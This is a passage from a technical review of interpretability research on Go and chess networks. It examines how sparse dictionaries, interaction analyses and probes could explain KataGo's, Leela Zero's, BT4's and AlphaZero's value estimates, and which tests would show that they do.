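where $N$ is the full set of chosen stones. If the OR part accounts for everything in the example, the effects are 3 for A, 4 for B and −2 for the pair, which also add up to 5. With only A on the board, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, as it should be. The same values thus allow more than one description, and Zhou and colleagues look for the one with the smallest total of absolute effects. That total is 5 for the AND description and 9 for the OR description, so the method prefers the first.

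If every subset may have an interaction, the formulas reproduce the network's output on all 1,024 boards by construction, so the empirical question is how few interactions are enough. Zhou and colleagues ranked the interactions by strength in 50 positions and found that more than 90% had small effects. With a threshold of 15% of the strongest effect, a position typically has 100 to 250 salient interactions, a modest reduction from 1,024 values that depend on only ten stones. They also found that the summed interactions closely match the network's outputs, but the printed formula for this check includes the weak interactions, so the match is not evidence of sparsity.

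The method also favours simple interactions. At first, most of the salient interactions involved many stones, which made them hard to interpret and unlikely to recur in other games. Zhou and colleagues trace this to KataGo's training on boards with similar numbers of white and black stones, because the log odds level off when one colour far outnumbers the other. They subtract a learned offset for each difference in the number of stones, and can add a heavier penalty for interactions of six or more stones. The resulting sets are smaller, but they explain a corrected score rather than exactly the value KataGo outputs.

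To find common patterns, the team looked for "coalitions", sets of stones that appear together in many interactions. A coalition $T$ receives a share of every interaction that contains it:

$$\varphi(T) = \sum_{S \supseteq T} \frac{|T|}{|S|}\,\big[I_{\text{and}}(S) + I_{\text{or}}(S)\big].$$

If the interaction among stones 1, 3 and 8 is 0.6, and the interaction among those three and stone 9 is −0.4, the score for the coalition of stones 1, 3 and 8 is 0.6 − ¾ × 0.4 = 0.3. The team chose and annotated 50 coalitions by hand, with guidance from professional players.

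The professionals could explain some of the scores. In one position, adding a white stone to a coalition lowered White's score, and they agreed that the surrounding stones had already made that move a waste. Other scores confused them. In the same position, one coalition of three stones scored 1.00 in White's favour, while another that shared two of those stones scored 1.15 in Black's. In another position, replacing one stone in a four-stone coalition changed the score from 1.34 to −1.71.

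Zhou and colleagues hope that such conflicts contain new knowledge for human players, but the conflicts may come from the method. Removing one stone from a wall can free a trapped group and decide the game, so a coalition's score depends partly on how KataGo evaluates boards that no real game would produce. The agreements are also weak evidence, because the professionals co-wrote the paper and interpreted the scores after seeing them. In a stricter test, independent players would predict the scores.

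Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method explains the value directly. But it can't show how KataGo computes that value, since any two networks with the same outputs on these 1,024 boards would get the same interactions. An interaction is also specific to particular stones on one board, whereas a dictionary feature is the same direction in every position, so researchers can check its label on new games.

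### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Du intervened inside a network to study the ladder, a tactic in which the attacker repeatedly puts a group in atari. The defender extends the group by one stone each time, and it runs diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures it. The group can escape if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in its path.

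Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo gets the outcome of ladders from a separate routine. Leela Zero's only inputs are the stones on the board over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. It is a convolutional network with 40 layers and 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point of the board.

Du made 50 pairs of positions, one with a breaker and one without. The average log probability of the move that continues the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, equivalent to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. Du then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it, and measured how much of the gap this closed:

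$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the log probability of the ladder move. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to lowering the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%.

The judgement forms about as early as the architecture permits. Leela Zero can pass information at most two points per layer in each direction, so in one example, information about the breaker must pass through at least four layers before it can affect the ladder move. Channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4. Du concludes that the network uses simple heuristics for ladders and does not search. The few channels that seemed to play out the ladder had no causal role in the choice of move.

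Channel 118, which Du calls a "breaker indicator", does not depend on there being a ladder to break. Moving one of the attacker's stones to remove the ladder changed the policy completely but left the channel almost unchanged. The channel may just mark enemy stones in a certain direction, while other parts of the network determine whether they matter. It also covers only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. The other three directions seem to have their own channels.

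A sparse dictionary might add less in Leela Zero than in a transformer, because single channels in Leela Zero often hold the same readable information through many layers. A dictionary could still help explain how channel 118 forms. Du identified 154 layer-channel combinations that feed this channel, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

These interventions measured the probability of a move, not the value. To study the value, Du examined the weights of the value head, which combines the 256 channels into a single board-sized grid. Signals for and against the player to move occupy different points of this grid, in two checkerboard patterns offset by one column. A dictionary that treats each point separately, as Lin and colleagues' dictionaries treat each square, might therefore find value features whose locations mean nothing to a Go player.

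The weights show where the network stores the value but not which facts about the position produce it. One candidate is expected territory. In the comments on Du's post, Wu describes activations that look like a map of expected territory in a small network trained only to predict human moves. This is only a visual observation and doesn't test whether such a map affects a value.

### The misjudged ring

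KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups would be a good test of whether features can explain a network's evaluation, because researchers can produce the error at will. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large group that loops back and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

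To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of boards that differ by a stone or two. The ring is closed on one board and broken on the other, but the best move and the fate of every group are the same on both. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed across the whole board, and earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the team kept the ring closed and compared KataGo with a later version trained on such positions. They did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was broken on both boards.

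It is unclear what these channels represent. Closing the ring greatly changes KataGo's evaluation in some of these pairs, so the channels may encode only the result, that the group is safe or that its owner is winning. This would fit with the difference being fainter when the ring-shaped group really was alive, and with its sign depending on whose turn it was. Wang and colleagues also caution that the channels may not be the root cause, since the retrained network's activations already diverge from the original's around layer 21. They did not ablate or steer them, so there is no causal evidence that the channels produce the wrong value.

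In the same comments, Wu suggests that the network may pass a partial count of eyes from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, the count could go around several times and include the same eye more than once. Two or more eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it, so this overcounting would make the network certain that the ring will live. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu adds that breaking the ring removes the misjudgement in many positions, even if the group inside it stays surrounded. This is evidence that the ring matters, but the network might be overcounting liberties instead of eyes. Wu recommends investigating eyes first because the network only needs to count to two.

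*Adversarial policies in Go* lists several other Go programs that lose to the same attack as KataGo, including Leela Zero and a transformer trained to test whether the weakness was limited to convolutional networks. More training has not removed the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new version of the attack that won 56% of its games against the KataGo network of May 2024, which had trained on ring positions and was using 65,536 visits per move.

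A dictionary feature labelled "ring" would probably be too coarse. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists many differences that affect such a fight, including the size of the ring, the size of its eye and whether the group inside is alive. With the pairs of boards, one could test features without settling on a label. One could train a dictionary on KataGo's layers 21 to 26, find the features that are active only when the ring is closed, and ablate them to see whether the win estimate returns to its level for the broken ring. Copying these features onto a board with a broken ring should make KataGo rate a doomed group as safe.

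## How can one test whether features explain a network's evaluation?

A dictionary explains a network's evaluation if someone who knows which features are active, and what they stand for, can account for the value that comes out. There are at least five ways to test this, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. A feature's activation correlates with the value.
2. The value stays about the same when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation vector.
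3. Ablating or steering a feature changes the value in the way its label predicts.
4. A small set of features is enough to reproduce the value.
5. A person who has only the labels, and no activations, can predict how the value changes from one position to another.

High explained variance is not one of these tests, because a dictionary can reproduce 99% of the variance in a layer and still lose the information the network uses to evaluate a position. Passing one test also doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, a single feature may shift the value as its label predicts, even if the dictionary misses most of what the value depends on.

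### Features that track the value

The feature in Leela's layer 14 that tends to fire when the predicted value is above 0.8 passes the first test. A feature that counts White's extra pieces would also pass, even if the value head never uses it, because the side with more pieces usually wins. Comparing only positions with equal material removes that confounder, but others will remain.

Correlations are also easy to find by searching thousands of features. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) compared the best single feature for each of several text labels, such as an emotion or a news topic, with the best single raw coordinate of the dictionary's input. The raw coordinates did better on average in all 18 settings. A chess study would therefore have to show that its best feature tracks the value more closely than the best raw coordinate does.

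### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Let $V(x)$ be the value that the rest of the network computes from an activation vector $x$, and let $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ be the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If $\varepsilon$ is small, replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ changes the value by

$$V(\hat{x}) - V(x) \approx -\nabla V(x)\cdot \varepsilon .$$

The gradient $\nabla V(x)$ gives the rate at which the value changes in each direction. To first order, only the part of the reconstruction error along the gradient affects the value, whereas explained variance counts errors in all directions equally.

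Suppose that a layer's activations have a mean of zero and a total variance of 100, and that one direction $u$ accounts for 1% of that variance. The component along $u$ is +1 in half of the positions and −1 in the other half. The value head outputs 0.4 times this component, so the value is either +0.4 or −0.4. A dictionary that reconstructs every other direction perfectly but omits $u$ has a squared error of 1 in every position, so it explains 1 − 1/100, or 99%, of the variance. But the value computed from its reconstruction is 0 in every position. A dictionary containing only $u$ would explain 1% of the variance and give the correct value in every position.

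This is the worst case. If the errors were spread over all directions in proportion to their variance, a dictionary with the same 99% explained variance would lose only 1% of the value's variance. If the value depends linearly on one direction with a share $s$ of the layer's variance, a dictionary that leaves a share $r$ unexplained can lose at most $r/s$ of the value's variance. Guaranteeing 90% of the value's variance in the example would therefore require an explained variance of 99.9%. The weakest dictionaries for BT4 have an explained variance only somewhat above 0.6, which doesn't guarantee that they preserve any of the value's variance unless the value depends on a direction with more than 40% of that layer's variance.

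Sparse training probably leaves larger errors on rare features, since a dictionary with limited capacity gains most from representing common ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far rarer than others. Four types of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In chess, the evaluation sometimes depends on a rare fact, such as a trapped queen, and a dictionary would miss such facts first.

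Better reconstruction may come with worse features. In *SynthSAEBench*, a test on artificial data with 16,384 known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that Matryoshka dictionaries had the best features despite poor reconstruction. Another method, which selects features one at a time and fits each to what the earlier ones left over, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple because of a similar concern.

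The effect of reconstruction errors on the evaluation also depends on the design of the value head. In Monroe and colleagues' architecture, the value head averages the final vectors of all 64 squares. Averaging shrinks independent errors to an eighth of their typical size, but it doesn't shrink an error that is the same on every square. Losing a feature that fires all over the board when one side is winning would produce errors that don't cancel.

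### Measuring how much of the value survives

The direct test is to run the network on the reconstruction and compare the two values over many positions:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[V(\hat{x}) - V(x)]^2}{\text{Var}\,V(x)} .$$

It helps to measure value errors in log odds, because a value near +1 barely moves even when the network's internal estimate changes a lot. On the raw scale, a test set full of won positions would hide large errors. The spread of positions also matters because, if most of the variation in value comes from material, a dictionary that preserves only the material count will score well. A second score on positions with equal material would reveal this problem.

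The choice of baseline can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a GPT-2 dictionary with 768 features recovers 91.5% of the model's loss when the baseline is an activation of zeros, but 87.6% when it is the average activation. Zeros are an unnatural input, so almost any dictionary looks good by comparison. The formula above avoids this problem because it compares the error with the variation in the value itself.

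A perfect score doesn't show what the features mean. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has room for more features than the data contain, many different solutions reach zero reconstruction error, and some of them match none of the true features. The analysis treats the true features as active one at a time, which is a fair approximation only for very sparse data. A dictionary with no reconstruction error preserves every value exactly, so it passes the second test whatever its features stand for.

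### The part that the dictionary leaves out

If the value is a linear function of the activation with gradient $g$, it splits into an offset, one contribution per feature, and a remainder:

$$v = v_0 + \sum_i f_i\,(g\cdot d_i) + g\cdot\varepsilon .$$

Suppose the value is +0.60 and the offset is zero. A passed-pawn feature contributes +0.35, an exposed-king feature −0.15, and the remainder +0.40. The two features together account for only 0.20 of the 0.60, even though "the passed pawn outweighs the exposed king" sounds like an explanation and gives the correct sign. Unless a study reports the remainder next to the features, a reader can't tell whether the features account for all of the value or only a third of it.

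To find out what the remainder $\varepsilon$ contains, one can run the network on the average activation plus $\varepsilon$, with all the features held at their averages. If the resulting values still separate winning positions from losing ones, the dictionary has left out part of the evaluation. When the information is redundant, the reconstruction and the remainder may each be enough to produce roughly the right value.

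Kutasov and Steinberg kept the remainder in place when they amplified the check features. That is the right choice for testing particular features, since nothing else should change. A test of the whole dictionary should leave the remainder out, because adding it back to the reconstruction restores the original activation, so any dictionary would pass.

### How an output layer's scaling changes the features

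One remedy for a lost evaluation is to train the dictionary with a loss that weights errors by how much they affect the output. Xiao and Wilson's main experiments examine how this weighting affects the features. They studied the readout, the final linear layer that turns a network's last hidden vector into output scores, which amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second. This is the same as the gradient argument, but with many outputs instead of one value.

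Xiao and Wilson compared dictionaries trained on the scores with dictionaries trained on the same information after removing the amplification. They used artificial data with 16 known factors in eight dimensions and measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true factor and its learned match. When the strongest amplification was 100 times the weakest, recovery was 0.506 for dictionaries trained on the scores and 0.913 for those trained without the amplification. When amplification was equal in all directions, both reached 0.913.

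Which method does better depends on where the factors come from. In that experiment, the factors existed before the readout amplified them. In a separate comparison at the same ratio of 100, Xiao and Wilson built the factors into the scores instead, and training on the scores then did better, by 0.836 to 0.482. So removing the amplification helps if the network's own features are simple in the hidden layer, but not in general. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand whether the features are simple there.

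They also tested small networks that play two games, bargaining (a negotiation with hidden information) and Goofspiel with seven cards, in which players bid cards for prizes. Removing the amplification raised the explained variance of the move scores from 0.880 to 0.914 in bargaining and from 0.765 to 0.864 in Goofspiel. These are averages over only three trained networks per game, and explained variance fell slightly for one of the Goofspiel networks. Some of the gain may reflect short training. In a test on a language model with six possible answers, training for longer cut a similar advantage from 0.0198 to 0.0016. The study does not include chess or Go, and it decomposes only move scores, not values.

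A value head needs a different version of the method. A head that predicts win, draw and loss has three scores, and only their differences matter, so there are just two directions to decompose at the output. A dictionary of two numbers would explain very little. One would have to apply the weighting further back in the network, for example by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\varepsilon\|_2^2 + \mu\,\big(\nabla V(x)\cdot\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

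In the worked example, missing the direction $u$ adds 1 to the loss without the extra term and 97 with $\mu = 600$, about as much as missing all the other directions together. A dictionary trained with the extra term should therefore preserve the value, but Xiao and Wilson's artificial data are a reason to check whether the term also makes the features worse.

### Changing a feature and watching the value

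The third test is whether ablating a feature changes the value in the direction, and in the positions, that its label implies. Ablating a feature labelled "one's own king is exposed" should raise the player's value while the opponent still has a queen, and should have much less effect after the queens are traded. A study should also record all three outcome probabilities. Ablating a feature for bishops on opposite colours, a well-known drawing factor, might change the prediction from 40% win, 50% draw and 10% loss to 50%, 30% and 20%. The difference between win and loss would stay at +0.3, so a study that recorded only that difference would miss the effect.

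Testing whether features explain a network's evaluation requires random controls. In Xiao and Wilson's steering tests, learned directions raised a chosen emotion label in one language model more than the strongest control did, by 7.7% of the largest possible gain. In Goofspiel, however, the learned directions had a smaller effect than the strongest set of random ones.

Scores that rely on ablation can go wrong in other ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined two standard scores for language-model dictionaries that measure whether ablating the features for one concept affects only that concept. When the ablation covered 500 features, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained, as if an untrained dictionary were better. A similar score for a network's value estimates would need to be tested on dictionaries saved at different stages of training.

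Single ablations can also miss redundant features. Suppose two features both carry the information that White is a queen ahead, and either one is enough. Let the log odds of a win be

$$L = 3\,\min(1,\; a + b),$$

with both activations $a$ and $b$ equal to 1. The win probability is then about 95%. Ablating $a$ alone leaves it at 95%, and so does ablating $b$ alone. Ablating both brings it down to 50%. The opposite error occurs if the value needs both features, as in $L = 3ab$. Each ablation then removes the whole 3, and the two effects add up to twice the total.

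Ablating the pair as well as each member reveals both cases. The quantity

$$L(a,b) - L(a,0) - L(0,b) + L(0,0)$$

is −3 for the redundant pair and +3 for the pair that works only together. It is the same calculation that Zhou and colleagues applied to stones on KataGo's board. With 30 features active on each of 64 squares, a single BT4 dictionary offers about 1.8 million pairs per position, so one can't try them all. A reasonable shortcut is to ablate groups of features with similar directions or labels. The group should include features from other layers, since BT4 seems to hold the same information in several.

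### A few features that are enough

In the fourth test, one keeps a small set of features at their true activations, sets all other features to their average, and leaves out the dictionary's reconstruction error. If the network still gives nearly its original value, the set is sufficient. Plotting the share of the value recovered against the number of features kept would show whether ten features are enough or a thousand are needed.

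Among thousands of positive and negative feature contributions, many small subsets will add up to the network's evaluation of any one position by coincidence. The features chosen for one position should therefore also account for the network's new evaluation after a small change to the board, such as moving a pawn, without being chosen again.

A single feature that represents who is winning can pass this test and the earlier ones. Some direction near the output must encode the value for the value head to read, and a dictionary that finds this direction recovers the evaluation without explaining it. To explain why the network evaluates a position as winning for White, the features in the set should correspond to facts on the board, or there should be a path from such facts to the "winning" feature, as in the reasoning pathways that Lin and colleagues drew for moves.

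### Predicting the value from the labels

In the last test, a person predicts how the value will change between two similar positions without seeing the activations. The person sees only the positions, the features' labels, and each feature's average effect on the value. The prediction fails if the dictionary leaves out something important or if the labels are wrong.

Labels usually come from the inputs that activate a feature most, which reveal little about the inputs that should activate it but don't. To measure how often features miss such inputs, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's examples. Of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found most of the texts that failed to activate a feature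 indistinguishable from the real examples.

Most well-labelled features did well, but the study had already excluded rare features. In BT4, several accurately labelled features are active in under a tenth of the cases their labels cover. If a feature adds 0.2 to the value when active, but is active in only one of ten positions that fit its label, a reader who trusts the label will overestimate the feature's contribution by 0.2 in the other nine.

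A failed prediction may be due to a poor label or a poor feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, criticize the usual way of scoring features, in which a language model predicts activations from a one-sentence label, because the score mixes the two. When a person predicts the network's evaluation, one could repeat the test and show the person the true activations. If the predictions become accurate, the labels were at fault.

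A strong player may predict the value well from knowledge of chess alone, so the comparison should include players who get no labels and players who get labels shuffled among the features. Positions that the network evaluates wrongly would be the most informative. For example, a Go player who sees a doomed ring-shaped group would expect a low value for the side that owns it, while KataGo gives that side a near-certain win. Labels that led the player to predict this mistake would have to contain information about KataGo, not just about Go.

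### Different dictionaries for the same network

All five tests use one dictionary, and another training run might have produced a different one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, and 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000. Earlier work had found more overlap, over 90% in some cases, with smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design. TopK dictionaries, the kind trained on BT4, overlapped less than ReLU ones.

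Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes also divide the same information differently. Some features of a larger dictionary are new, and adding them to a smaller dictionary improves its reconstruction. Other features combine ones that the smaller dictionary keeps separate. For instance, a feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany.

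Two dictionaries could also explain the same evaluation with different features. Suppose a safe king adds 0.2 to the value and a passed pawn adds 0.1. One dictionary has a feature for each, while another has a combined feature that adds 0.3 when both are present. Both give the right total, so both would pass the replacement test, and there may be no fact about which set of features the network really uses. Researchers can check whether the total effect of king safety is the same in both.

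In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that almost always reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction and of the model's prediction accuracy. Removing the unstable ones did little harm, even when the team removed four times as many of them. The unstable features of different runs also lay in roughly the same subspace, which the dictionaries seem to divide in different ways.

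This suggests that explanations of a network's evaluation should rely on features that recur across several trained dictionaries, and that unstable features should be ablated as a group. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured the average loss on text, and a feature that hardly affects a policy might still matter for the value. Stability also varies with the number of features active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves the agreement between runs by tying each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector.

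### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also asked how well a dictionary can score if it has learned very little. They trained dictionaries on language models with some weights fixed at random values or held close to them. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept. "Editing" measures whether swapping feature activations changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

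| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within cosine 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions within cosine 0.95 of a random start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second row is the most striking because its dictionaries match the trained one on editing and come close on label quality, 0.88 against 0.90. But training can still change these dictionaries substantially, since a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction that helps in training. At a cosine of 0.95 that component shrinks to 0.31, and editing drops only slightly, so this freedom to move does not explain the whole result. With fixed directions, editing falls to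 0.55. Across all of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 20 of 30 on editing and 21 of 30 on probing. They present the result as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

A correlation with the value, a value that changes little after replacement, or a successful edit is therefore weak evidence that features explain an evaluation until a dictionary with random directions has failed the same test. The fourth test may distinguish learned from random dictionaries more clearly. If the learned features match what the value head uses, a few of them should be enough to build that direction, while a random dictionary would need many.

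A random dictionary is a different control from a random network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that dictionaries trained on language models with random weights often get label scores similar to those from trained models. The random-weights chess model, by contrast, scored close to zero on board reconstruction, so the trained one contains something for a dictionary to find. Testing whether the dictionary's learned directions are any better than random ones would take one more training run with the decoder frozen.

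## How much of a chess network's evaluation do features explain?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a chess network's evaluation dictionary features explain, but there are related results on value outputs. Regressions link AlphaZero's value to concepts such as material and king safety, two features in Leela's BT4 track the predicted value, and using a dictionary's reconstruction in Maia-2 barely changes its win-rate predictions. The look-ahead experiments provide causal evidence linking one of Leela's attention heads to the value, and Zhou and colleagues divided KataGo's value among sets of stones, but neither used a dictionary.

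### AlphaZero's value as a sum of human concepts

For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a team from DeepMind and Google Brain tried to predict the value head's output from a few numbers that a program can compute from the board:

$$\hat v = \tanh(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf c + b).$$

The vector $\mathbf c$ lists a position's concept scores, and $\mathbf w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset to fit. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and is the last step of AlphaZero's value head. The team fitted the formula to 100,000 positions from human games, and repeated the fit for networks saved at different points in a million-step training run.

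In the simplest version, $\mathbf c$ holds five numbers: how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent. By 128,000 steps the weights, measured in pawns, were close to the values beginners learn (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen). If a pawn had a weight of 0.2, for example, an extra pawn would give a value of about 0.20, an extra rook 0.76 and an extra queen 0.95.

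This formula gives the same value to every position with the same material difference. The team also excluded positions where both sides have the same pieces, so the piece weights don't explain why AlphaZero's evaluation favors one side when material is level.

Minimising squared errors gave piece weights that were systematically too low, so the team minimised absolute errors instead. The low weights were likely due to exchanges. When White has just captured a queen and Black is about to take White's queen in return, White is a queen ahead on the board but has gained nothing. Squaring the errors gives such positions a lot of influence, which would lower the queen's weight.

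A second version used six scores from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8: material, imbalance (a correction for how the remaining pieces combine), mobility, king safety, threats and space. The team divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. According to the journal version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the weights for material and space were clearly different from zero after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became substantial only from 32,000. The weight for imbalance stayed close to zero.

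Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between the saved networks before he saw these results. He thought the 32,000-step network beat the 16,000-step one because it evaluated material better, and the next improvement was mainly in king safety. This matches the order in which the weights grew, although the games also depended on the policy and search.

### How much is left over?

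The main text of the study reports the weights but no measure of fit, so it doesn't show how much of the value the six concepts leave unexplained. Weights can be estimated precisely even when the fit is poor. Suppose that, before the tanh, material typically moves the value by 0.3 in either direction and everything else moves it by 0.5, independently of material. With 100,000 positions, the estimate of material's weight could be very accurate, but material would explain only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or 26%, of the variance.

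The study reports an explained variance above 75% for a probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations. This shows that much of what Stockfish computes is available inside AlphaZero, but it doesn't show how much of that AlphaZero uses to compute its own value.

The probe's largest errors suggest that the six concepts don't capture the effect of unfinished exchanges. In 12 of the worst cases, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for an unfinished exchange because its search plays the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to predict the result. A formula built from Stockfish's scores would therefore probably do badly in such positions.

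The team also found that probes could read imbalance from early layers but not from the last one, and considered this consistent with imbalance having no direct role in the evaluation. However, Stockfish's material score also became harder to read in later layers, even though material is one of the best predictors of the value. More likely, the network has combined material with other considerations by the last layer. If so, a dictionary trained near the output will tend to find the finished evaluation, and researchers will have to look in earlier layers for the considerations behind it.

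### An early dictionary for AlphaZero

The same study decomposed AlphaZero's activations with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of the 20 layers has 256 numbers per square, none of them negative. The team stacked the squares of 10,000 positions into a matrix $Z$ and approximated it as

$$Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega \ge 0,\; F \ge 0 .$$

The 36 rows of $F$ are patterns across the 256 channels, like a dictionary's feature directions. $\Omega$ gives the strength of each pattern on each square, like the feature activations. Since no entry in either matrix can be negative, the patterns can't cancel each other.

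Some of the factors were easy to interpret. One in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally in one direction, but only up to three squares away, because a convolutional network needs several layers to pass information across the board. A factor in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

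Most factors in later layers remained unexplained. The team suggests that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that activations may no longer correspond to the squares they sit on, or that the factors may be too complex to interpret without tracing them to earlier layers. The number does look small, since BT4's dictionaries have 16 times as many features as the vectors have dimensions and this one has about a seventh as many. It can't give separate directions to more concepts than there are channels, so it can't undo superposition.

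The team did not connect the factors to the value head's output, though this would have been simple for the last layer. AlphaZero's value head starts with a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same weights to the 256 numbers on every square. A factor's contribution to a filter is therefore its strength on the square times the dot product of the factor's vector and the filter's weights. Calculating this would have shown which of the 36 factors contribute most strongly to the value head's input.

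### What a feature can pass to the value head

The design of the value head limits what a feature in the last layer can contribute. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program for limited computing power whose value head keeps the squares separate. The head reduces each square to two numbers and passes all 128 numbers to a layer of 48 units. Monroe and colleagues' head for Maia-3 instead averages the squares before its first layer, which has 128 units.

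Let $x_s$ be the final vector on square $s$. Leaving out offsets and normalisation, the first layer of units receives

$$\sum_s W_s P\,x_s \quad\text{(squares kept separate)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad W\,\frac{1}{64}\sum_s x_s \quad\text{(squares averaged)} .$$

The matrix $P$ compresses each square's vector, and $W_s$ holds the weights for square $s$. A feature with direction $d$ and activation $a_s$ on square $s$ contributes $\sum_s a_s W_s P d$ to the first kind of head and $\frac{1}{64}\big(\sum_s a_s\big) W d$ to the second.

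With averaging, only a feature's total activation matters. If a passed-pawn feature is equally active whether the pawn is on a3 or on a7, one step from becoming a queen, it contributes the same amount in both cases. For the network to value the a7 pawn more, an earlier layer has to activate the feature more strongly there or activate another feature.

A head that keeps the squares separate can weight a7 more than a3, but compressing each square to two numbers loses other information. If the compression maps a feature's direction to zero, the feature has no effect on the head's output, however active it is. It could still affect the policy. In a short test with one random seed, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* found that keeping 32 numbers per square improved the network's total loss by only 0.003 and made its predictions of the result slightly worse. Two numbers per square may therefore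 be enough, perhaps because the earlier layers have already mostly evaluated the position.

### BT4's two value features

Lin and colleagues identified two features in BT4's layer 14 that follow the predicted value. By their rule, the high-value feature should be active on every square when the value is above 0.8, and on no square otherwise. By this rule, its precision is 89.9% and its recall is 41.6%. The low-value feature, for values below −0.8, has a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 77.7%.

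The sharp threshold makes the precision look worse than it is, since an activation at a value of 0.79 counts as a full error. But precision is hard to judge without knowing how common values above 0.8 are. If a third of all positions had such values, a feature that fired at random would have a precision of 33%. The recall of 41.6% is also ambiguous, because the feature could be active on every square in only some winning positions, or in every winning position but only on some squares.

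Neither feature explains why BT4 evaluates a position as it does. Both are in the last layer (layer 14, counting from 0), and each rule compares its feature with the output that the network computes immediately afterward. A player who sees that the high-value feature is active learns that BT4 rates the position as nearly won, but not whether this is because of an extra rook or an exposed king. The two rules also leave out all values between −0.8 and 0.8, where most of the difficult judgements lie.

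It isn't known whether the value head uses these features. Lin and colleagues measure all effects on BT4's output as changes in a move's probability, so their reasoning pathways explain only the policy.

### Does Maia-2's evaluation survive reconstruction?

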